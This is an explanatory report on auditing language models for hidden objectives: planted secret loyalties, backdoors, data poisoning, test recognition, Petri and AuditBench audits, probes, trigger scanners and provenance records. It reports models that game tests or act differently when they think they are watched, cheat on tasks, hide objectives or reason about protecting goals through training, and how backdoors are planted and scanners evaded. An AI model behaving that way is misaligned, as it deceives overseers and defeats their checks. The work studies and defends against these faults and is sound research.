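The current version of Petri, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seed instructions and allows up to 30 turns in a conversation. The judge can score 38 traits from 1 to 10 and must cite the messages that justify each score. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, partly so that other companies would regard the results as neutral. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

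In its first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. It called the results very provisional because 111 scenarios leave out many unusual situations and the auditing model's abilities limit what it can find. One finding showed why someone has to read the transcripts. Some models, placed in a fictional company and given a lot of freedom, tried to report the company's wrongdoing to outsiders, and a few did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that the models' behaviour depended on how much freedom they had, whether the company's leaders were involved and how serious the wrongdoing was.

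Petri works best on faults that show up in many situations. The auditor model can find a narrow loyalty only if it builds a scenario that happens to meet the hidden condition.

### Loyal-looking answers from a sound model

Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits at each level of auditor knowledge for every planted model and every original. The scores did not reliably distinguish corrupted models from sound ones until the auditor model knew both the politician and the condition.

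With full knowledge, the auditor model could play the kind of user who triggers the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger read these transcripts themselves and found loyal behaviour in 40% of the audits of the smallest corrupted model, 50% for the middle one and 40% for the largest. However, the smallest *uncorrupted* model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so at that size such answers were, if anything, a sign that the model was sound. With only 20 audits of each model, the gap could be chance, but such answers clearly could not serve as evidence of corruption. A small model with weak safeguards may go along with an extreme user, whichever politician the user supports.

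The audits could also miss a loyalty that was present. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data containing only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% loyalty examples. These models showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations. In Petri audits with full knowledge, one of them showed it three times in 20 and the other two never did. The auditor model could not reproduce the right condition even with a description of it. Lamerton and Roger think this suggests that their planted loyalties are unusually narrow, and they expect that an attacker with more resources could make one that activates more reliably.

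### Swapping the politician

A matched control can separate a specific loyalty from a general willingness to help extremists. Lamerton and Roger repeated the full-knowledge audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in turn. On prepared questions, the model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the true beneficiary and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. The true beneficiary also stood out on three of the four Petri scores they used. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive because, with 50 answers for each name, the uncertainty ranges overlap. The beneficiary's range is about 10% to 31%, and the range for one of the others reaches 19%.

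The control worked only when the auditor already knew the condition. When Lamerton and Roger ran the Petri version with the politician's name alone, the loyalty appeared so rarely that swapping names showed no clear difference. An auditor who knows neither the condition nor the beneficiary would have to search through combinations of the two. Fifty possible conditions and 100 possible beneficiaries make 5,000 combinations, or 100,000 audits at 20 audits each. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive and suggest starting with the most plausible candidates.

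Auditing would be easier if the saboteur were careless. In another of their models, the loyalty was less precise and also appeared in conversations about other politicians. The judge flagged it in 19% of these cases, though the rate is probably nearer 13% after correcting for the judge's errors. It appeared most often with politicians who resembled the beneficiary, so an auditor could notice the pattern without guessing the exact name. Even with this model, though, the prepared questions revealed nothing until the auditor knew who the beneficiary was.

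### Reading the training data instead

A much simpler check did better. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each set of training data and asked it to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5, without any hint about politicians or loyalties. The last column is estimated from the share of loyalty examples in the data.

| Share of loyalty examples in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, loyalty examples | Loyalty examples to expect in a sample of 100 |
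|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | about 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | about 3 |

The monitor probably missed at least half of the loyalty examples in each sample. That matters less than it would in other tests, because an investigator needs to find only one example to start looking for the rest. Lamerton and Roger also needed far more training examples to instil their complex loyalties than to instil a simple backdoor, which gives an investigator more examples to find.

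False alarms are a bigger difficulty. In each sample, two ordinary conversations also got the top rating. If clean data produces about two flags per 100 conversations, the three flags found at the lowest share would hardly stand out until somebody read them. At the same rate, a clean set of a million conversations would produce about 20,000 flags. The planted examples also encouraged political violence, which is easy to recognise as bad training data. A conversation that praises one manufacturer's infusion pumps would probably not alarm anyone, and Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks may evade the check. In any case, the hospital has no access to the data.

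These results come from small open models from one family, with one rather extreme kind of loyalty. A larger model might be better at concealing its loyalty, or better able to describe it when asked.

### Training a model to report its own objectives

An auditor could try to make the model answer more honestly instead of asking it better questions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each exchange, the model answered a question, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The model's first answer was wrong in half of the exchanges. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that had learned to admit small factual errors would also admit to a hidden objective.

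They tested it on four long tasks in which the system prompt gave the model a second goal and told it to keep that goal secret. In one task, similar to the case of the hospital's assistant, the model had to book travel for conference visitors while secretly choosing only one airline, however expensive. The ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and reported one it did not have only 0% to 1% of the time. The F1 score combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Questioning scored 0 on the ordinary model and 0.98 on the fine-tuned one.

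Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the secret goal's details, depending on the task, and none from the ordinary model. Li and colleagues also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it accidentally revealed something, but this made no difference in three of the four tasks. The model still pursued its secret goals about as successfully as before the fine-tuning. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about hidden objectives, partly because some goals, such as booking an overpriced flight, were not obviously harmful.

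The method worked much worse when the researchers supplied the wrong answers in the training conversations instead of training the model to produce them. The model admitted its secret goals less often in two of the tasks and revealed no details about them in any task. The training seems to have depended on the model admitting its own mistakes.

The most important limitation is that the secret goals were in the prompt. A saboteur could corrupt the hospital's assistant that way, but an auditor with access to the system prompt could read the goal there. Lamerton and Roger trained their loyalty into the weights, and comparing the two studies suggests that this matters. When Li and colleagues wrote the opening words of a confession for Claude Sonnet 4, it revealed every detail of its secret goal, provided it had no cover story. The same technique got nothing from Lamerton and Roger's three main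 models until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. The comparison is not clean because the models also differed, but Li and colleagues likewise caution that their results may not carry over to objectives learned in training. A model might pursue such an objective without being able to describe it.

The fine-tuned model may also have confessed partly because it had become less obedient. When a system prompt and a user gave conflicting instructions, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. An auditor could avoid changing the deployed model by questioning a fine-tuned copy that has the transcript of the original's work. When Li and colleagues tried this, the copy detected hidden objectives nearly as well, but it recovered fewer details and the cover stories now misled it.

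### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in an audit as it does in ordinary use, which has become harder to defend. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of the reasoning that its o3 model wrote out before answering, during a stage of training intended to improve capabilities and not behaviour. When the model was given alignment tests, it wrote that it seemed to be in such a test in 2% of samples at the start of the stage and 20.6% by the end, although its training had included no such tests.

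OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, for example by following an instruction because a monitor might notice if it did not. If a model behaves well only because it believes it might be monitored, the good behaviour may disappear wherever it believes nobody is watching. OpenAI gives the example of a setting with strict limits on storing data, where a model might conclude that nobody will review its actions later. Such a model could pass an honest and well-designed audit and still misbehave in use.

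A passing result can be ambiguous, as one of OpenAI's tests shows. The test checked whether the model would falsify a log to avoid a penalty. The model took the wrong action 95.2% of the time at the end of capability training and 0.7% of the time in the released version. Over the same period, metagaming in its written reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the later training had taught the model to act well for good reasons, or whether the model still thinks about who is checking but no longer writes it down. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and the wrong action from 1.7% to 10.8%.

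Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that test recognition in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost none to nearly the level of their American rivals. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional.

The written reasoning does not show everything, so Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it found that in 43% of automated audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post that reports these numbers, objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication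 of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or whether the behaviour became better or worse.

Without that information, a reader cannot correct the test results. As a rough illustration, suppose an auditor runs 300 tests and finds no fault, but the model's recognition that it was being tested shaped its choices in 43% of them. Only the other 171 tests show how it acts when recognition plays no part, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The actual loss of information is probably greater, because the recognised tests are unlikely to be a random selection. Anthropic has found that Claude models often mistake harmful situations for tests, so an auditor may learn least from tests of the most serious misbehaviour.

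*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, describes a small experiment that measured the effect on behaviour directly. The experiment placed Anthropic's models in a test environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

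The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The announcement was also far more obvious than the clues in most tests. But a second observation in the post supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments in peralice's own benchmark of such traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so judging it by the traps alone would have made it seem more honest than it was.

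Developers of audit tools have responded by making their scenarios more realistic. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make tests harder for models to recognize. The current version can also reject messages from the auditor model that look artificial, although this filter is off by default. According to Meridian Labs, an add-on called Dish runs the model inside the same software as in real use, with its real system prompt and tools, and lets the auditor model interact with it only as a human user would. This removes many of the small mistakes that reveal that an environment is invented. However, it cannot disguise a request that is suspicious in itself, and an auditor testing whether the hospital's assistant would take a bribe from a manufacturer must eventually offer one.

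Some models also reason about how a test or training exercise will affect them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, noticed this in October 2026 while reading transcripts of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally considered that developers might train future models on its outputs. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. It did this unprompted, in scenarios that did not mention training.

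In the examples that Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training and so keep those goals. Hubinger and colleagues had to plant a backdoor to show that a fault can survive safety training, but a model that reasons this way might itself help a fault survive. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming during reinforcement learning. They want evaluators to study models during training and search the training transcripts for this kind of reasoning, because the reasoning may already have influenced what training changed by the time an auditor questions the finished model.

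## Experiments that examine the model's internals and training data

A model that detects a test can change its answers, but it cannot change its training data and may have difficulty disguising the internal activity that produces those answers. Researchers have therefore tried giving auditors access to one or both, again using planted models.

### A blind audit by four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the blind audit by Marks and colleagues that Lamerton and Roger mention. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, an objective connected with its own training. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements to score the chatbot's answers. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

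The researchers invented 52 mistakes of this kind. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes. They taught the model about all 52 through made-up documents and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. Since the 52 behaviours have only their high scores in common, the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of scoring well with reward models. They also trained it never to admit having this objective.

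Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three of them could search a representative sample of the training data, and the fourth could not. After the teams had investigated freely for a period, the researchers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with training data gave the right cause and identified the 52 mistakes, but the fourth team failed.

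All three successful teams found the small part of the data that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then read the list there, or prompt the model for everything it had learned about the subject. One researcher on the best-performing team found these documents after 90 minutes.

Auditors found clues just by talking to the model. It included chocolate in a sushi recipe, with the vague explanation that it added depth of flavour, and rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening words of a private planning note, the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. In a later test, the researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation, and the invented user's lines included a question that bore directly on the underlying problem. An auditor without the training data could collect clues like these, but the one team that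 lacked the data did not identify the cause.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model. A real fault may not come with documents that explain it. The teams also had an easier task than most auditors, since they knew something was wrong and received an example of it. No team audited a sound model, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have found a fault there too.

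### What sparse autoencoders add to a search

The researcher who needed only 90 minutes used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses the language model's activity as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, for example "recipes" or "errors in reward models". A list of the model's own active units is of little use to an auditor, because a single unit rarely corresponds to one recognisable concept.

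The researchers gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and browsed the features that became active. One feature responded most strongly to the training documents about reward models. At first the researchers thought they had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding, but an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by closeness in meaning, found the documents just as well from the same sentence. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving badly.

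The autoencoder did better when the auditor had no such hint. A search of the training data for text resembling the omelette recipe returns other recipes. But the researchers found that some of the features active while the model wrote its recipe were about reward models' mistakes. Switching these features on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. An auditor who noticed the hospital's assistant recommending an unexpected infusion pump could investigate in the same way if the developer granted access to the model's internals.

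### Fifty-six planted models and one investigator

Human auditors who have learned the answer cannot take the same test again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model as the investigator, which let them repeat the audit thousands of times. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, depend on the situation.

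The benchmark includes four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from documents that described it, and two from example conversations that displayed it. One model in each pair then received weaker training against confessing, and the other received stronger training. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this extra training, the models that learned from documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those that learned from conversations. The stronger training reduced both figures to 2% or less.

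The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and add to its system prompt. In most configurations it had one more tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each success rate in the table is based on 896 audits, 16 for each of the 56 models.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
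| None (ordinary chat) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, in large batches | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in large batches | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing from opening words that the auditor supplies, in large batches | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without batches | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of audits by Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
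| Pushing the internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Lamerton and Roger had used similar techniques on the secret loyalties they studied, with little success. The techniques worked better here because a helper model wrote batches of 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together, whereas the investigator working alone tried few prompts, often poor ones. Some of these techniques also require more access than a customer normally gets. To make a model continue raw text, an auditor has to control the formatting around each message, which a chat product like the hospital's assistant does not usually allow.

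The 35.5% for ordinary chat is an average over easy and hard cases. The investigator reliably noticed flattery and self-promotion without any extra tool, but it often failed to elicit the preference for Russia. The rates also don't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that had none, because every model had a planted fault and the investigator always had to submit guesses.

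### White-box tools and the way a fault was trained in

Sheshadri and colleagues tried five white-box tools. Two were sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which reads the model's provisional choice of next word partway through its computation. Two others were steering tools, which added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty or confession. The fifth was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

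White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 40.2% with ordinary chat, 46.9% with a white-box tool, and 86.6% with raw text continued in batches. White-box tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the success rate was between three and four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with ordinary chat.

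How the models were trained mattered as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall led because of its results on the two groups trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on the rest.

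The difference in training methods helps to explain why Marks and colleagues' teams did well and Lamerton and Roger's questions did badly. The model in the blind audit had learned about reward models from documents, while Lamerton and Roger used example conversations to train in loyalties. Nobody knows which kind a real saboteur's model would resemble. All 56 models may also be too easy to audit, because their developers added the fault through brief extra training, which tends to leave readable traces. A fault that grew gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse.

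Models with planted flaws can also have unintended ones. After their first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply too. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. If they had missed the error, this side effect of the planting could have distorted the comparison between tools.

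### When useful evidence does not lead to the right answer

For two of the behaviours, adding one tool changed the outcome. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In the easiest version, the investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. The number rose to 14 with an activation oracle and to 15 with two of the batch techniques.

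Another set of models praised the work of anyone from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped to find this. But when the investigator had the models write the user's messages, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, because their training had contained many such users. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies. With the weaker concealment training, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the model trained on conversations. The user's affiliation works much like a trigger, so the result is encouraging for audits of secret loyalties. A corrupted purchasing assistant might likewise write messages from undecided buyers, if its training had contained enough of them.

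More often, a tool produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe several causes. In two thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion without batches, the investigator never tried it. Sometimes a tool distracted the investigator, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and it pursued those faults. When the investigator had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without them. With the summaries, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but it found a strong concern for animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

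The investigator also sometimes misread relevant evidence. One set of models cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a better one might close some of this gap. Until someone shows that it does, a tool's success in a demonstration is weak evidence of what an auditor will achieve with it.

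### Probes that recognise a triggered prompt

A tool does not have to explain the internal activity to be useful. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested linear probes on the backdoored models of Hubinger and colleagues. Building such a probe takes four steps:

1. Give the model two short texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no.
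2. Record the internal activity at the last word of each text, as two long lists of numbers from the same layer.
3. Subtract one list from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity.
4. For any new prompt, measure how far the model's activity lies along that direction. A high value suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

The probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, even though the two texts contain neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The result held for several underlying models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour. In a control test on a model without a backdoor, the method found no separation.

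Other controls made the result less impressive. Probes built from pairs of texts about unrelated facts, one of them plainly false, scored up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 randomly chosen directions did poorly, but the best scored 95.3%. The researchers concluded that the backdoor had left an unusually strong signal, which many methods could have detected. They warned that the signal may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have such a signal.

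A probe classifies one prompt at a time, so it cannot find a trigger that the auditor never tries. It is better suited to monitoring a system in use, where real triggers eventually appear. Even there, most alarms can be false if the trigger is very rare. Suppose a probe catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in 1,000. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, the operator will get about 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

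*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch. A developer who disables the feature that reveals a backdoor may therefore leave the backdoor working.

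### Translating internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, whereas probes give a number and sparse autoencoders give a list of labels that someone has to interpret. They make two copies of the model. One learns to describe a pattern of internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description should have to carry the relevant information.

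This procedure does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, investigators with the tool did better than those with the baseline methods. They could succeed even without the training data, which the fourth team in the blind audit had also lacked.

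In the year to December 2026, Anthropic shifted its interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, towards work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, with less emphasis on a complete account of how models work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis for monitors in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had turned from full reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

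Anthropic's caution is credible partly because the company has reason to present its own tools favourably. It also fits the results of AuditBench, where white-box tools helped with some models and misled the investigator with others. But the alternative, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors can use white-box tools without trusting them if they treat an internal reading as a lead, then test it by changing the prompt or suppressing a feature. A reading that shows no fault deserves much less confidence, because nobody has measured how often the tools miss a well-hidden fault in models like these.

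### Scanners that search for a trigger

A scanner checks a finished model for backdoors before anyone uses the model. The largest research programme on this was probably TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, announced in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has comparable reference models, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It requires far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

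Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about large language models. These accept so many possible inputs, and an abstract concept or the course of a conversation can serve as a trigger in so many ways, that the report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft published a scanner that avoids searching through all possible inputs. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, had noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner makes use of this:

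1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write whatever comes next. It repeats this with 510 different settings. The output often includes fragments of training data.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each candidate string in front of a few simple questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string, the model's choice of words becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
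4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed insult, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. By the formula for a clean run of tests, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, so a buyer who wants to scan thousands of models would need a much larger trial. The 41 models are also less varied than the number suggests, because they share the same trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other recent scanners on part of the collection:

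| Base model | Planted models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single fragment did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. They did not test triggers that vary with the context.

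The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but its last step depends on the kind of misbehaviour. The researchers detected the fixed insult by measuring how similar the answers were to one another, and the insecure code by using a program that checks for security flaws. Scanning the hospital's assistant would require a comparable measure of slanted purchasing advice. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works only with access to the model files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and should not be regarded as a "silver bullet".

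A later experiment suggests how much the method depends on a fixed trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, whatever the exact words. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, as in the scanner's first step. Only one output was related to the backdoor, a plain question about a book title that would not have activated it. The experiment tested the scanner's premise and not the whole scanner, but if the trigger never appears in the leaked text, the later steps have no trigger to find.

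Weight analysis has also detected backdoors in some tests and been evaded in others. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered part of the trigger from 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models, though both underlying models were very small by current standards. When the researchers played an attacker who knew how the method worked, the method recovered none of 16 triggers, and the backdoors remained just as effective. The weights still contained signs of the trigger, so a better scan might find them, but an attacker could adapt to that scan too. This is a more ordinary obstacle than the undetectability theorems because it requires no cryptography.

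A trigger that a scanner finds is not proof of sabotage. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural" trojans, vulnerabilities that nobody planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as if it were a backdoor. Even after finding a backdoor, TrojAI's teams could reduce its effect but could not be certain of removing it without harming the model's normal work.

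### How few documents can plant a backdoor

The three successful teams in the blind audit found their answer in the training data, and Lamerton and Roger's simple data check did better than their questions. In both cases, the datasets were fairly small. Pretraining data is enormous, and an attacker needs to control very little of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite a figure of 250 malicious documents, from Souly, Rando and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

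Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

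Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's language, and in fine-tuning when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

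The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiment triggered simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language. A loyalty that adapts its arguments to the situation may need many more examples, as Lamerton and Roger's did. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. The experiment also does not show that 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion weights.

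Still, some forms of screening are impractical at this scale. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the word fragments a model reads. If the clean documents were about as long, the largest model was trained on roughly 155 million documents. A monitor that checked them at random would have to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance of finding even one poisoned document. If it checked all of them and wrongly flagged 2%, as Lamerton and Roger's monitor did, people would have to review about three million false alarms. A developer can do better by looking for unusual strings that recur in unrelated documents, although that would not catch a trigger without fixed wording.

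Fine-tuning data is a more promising place to look. At the same error rate, a set of 100,000 examples would produce about 2,000 false alarms, which a small team could read. Souly and colleagues note that defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison. But filtering cannot rule out every backdoor. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned a secret response that never appeared in its training data.

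### Records of where the data came from

Provenance records can narrow the search for corrupted training data. They show where each part of the data came from, who added it and when, and which training runs used it. A developer could then screen material from anonymous web pages or a new contractor more strictly than material from a trusted archive. If an auditor found one poisoned document, they could use the records to find everything else from the same source and every model trained on it. Reese and colleagues recommend sourcing data carefully and checking the provenance of models, alongside filters and monitoring during use.

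A provenance record shows where data came from, not how good it is. A page that an attacker wrote and published openly would still have an accurate entry, and an insider who can add data may also be able to edit the log. There is little experimental evidence on how much provenance helps. The teams in the blind audit received a sample that already contained the decisive documents, and Souly and colleagues studied how poisoning works, not how to trace it.

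The checksum and signatures that Banerjee and Aarne propose would link the recorded training run to the weights in use. Without that link, an auditor could examine a clean dataset that was used to train a different model. All of this depends on the developer's cooperation. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often get them from outside suppliers and cannot see the training data or process. The hospital is in that position with its purchasing assistant, and it usually does not have the weights either.

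## Outside tests and incidents involving deployed systems

Most of what customers know about hidden faults in finished products comes from outsiders such as government institutes, security companies, academics and ordinary users. Unlike researchers who study models with deliberately planted faults, these testers can't check their findings against a known answer, because nobody outside a company such as DeepSeek or xAI knows for certain what its models learned, or why.

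Three questions help in judging each case. Could the behaviour be due to chance or a flaw in the test? Did the testers use a matched control? Does the evidence show whether the behaviour was intended or was an accident, such as a side effect of the training data or of censorship rules?

### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious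 requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The first two results show weak defences against outsiders, which is a different fault from hidden corruption. The third is closer to a secret loyalty. But the announcement was partly political, with the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so confirmation from another source is useful.

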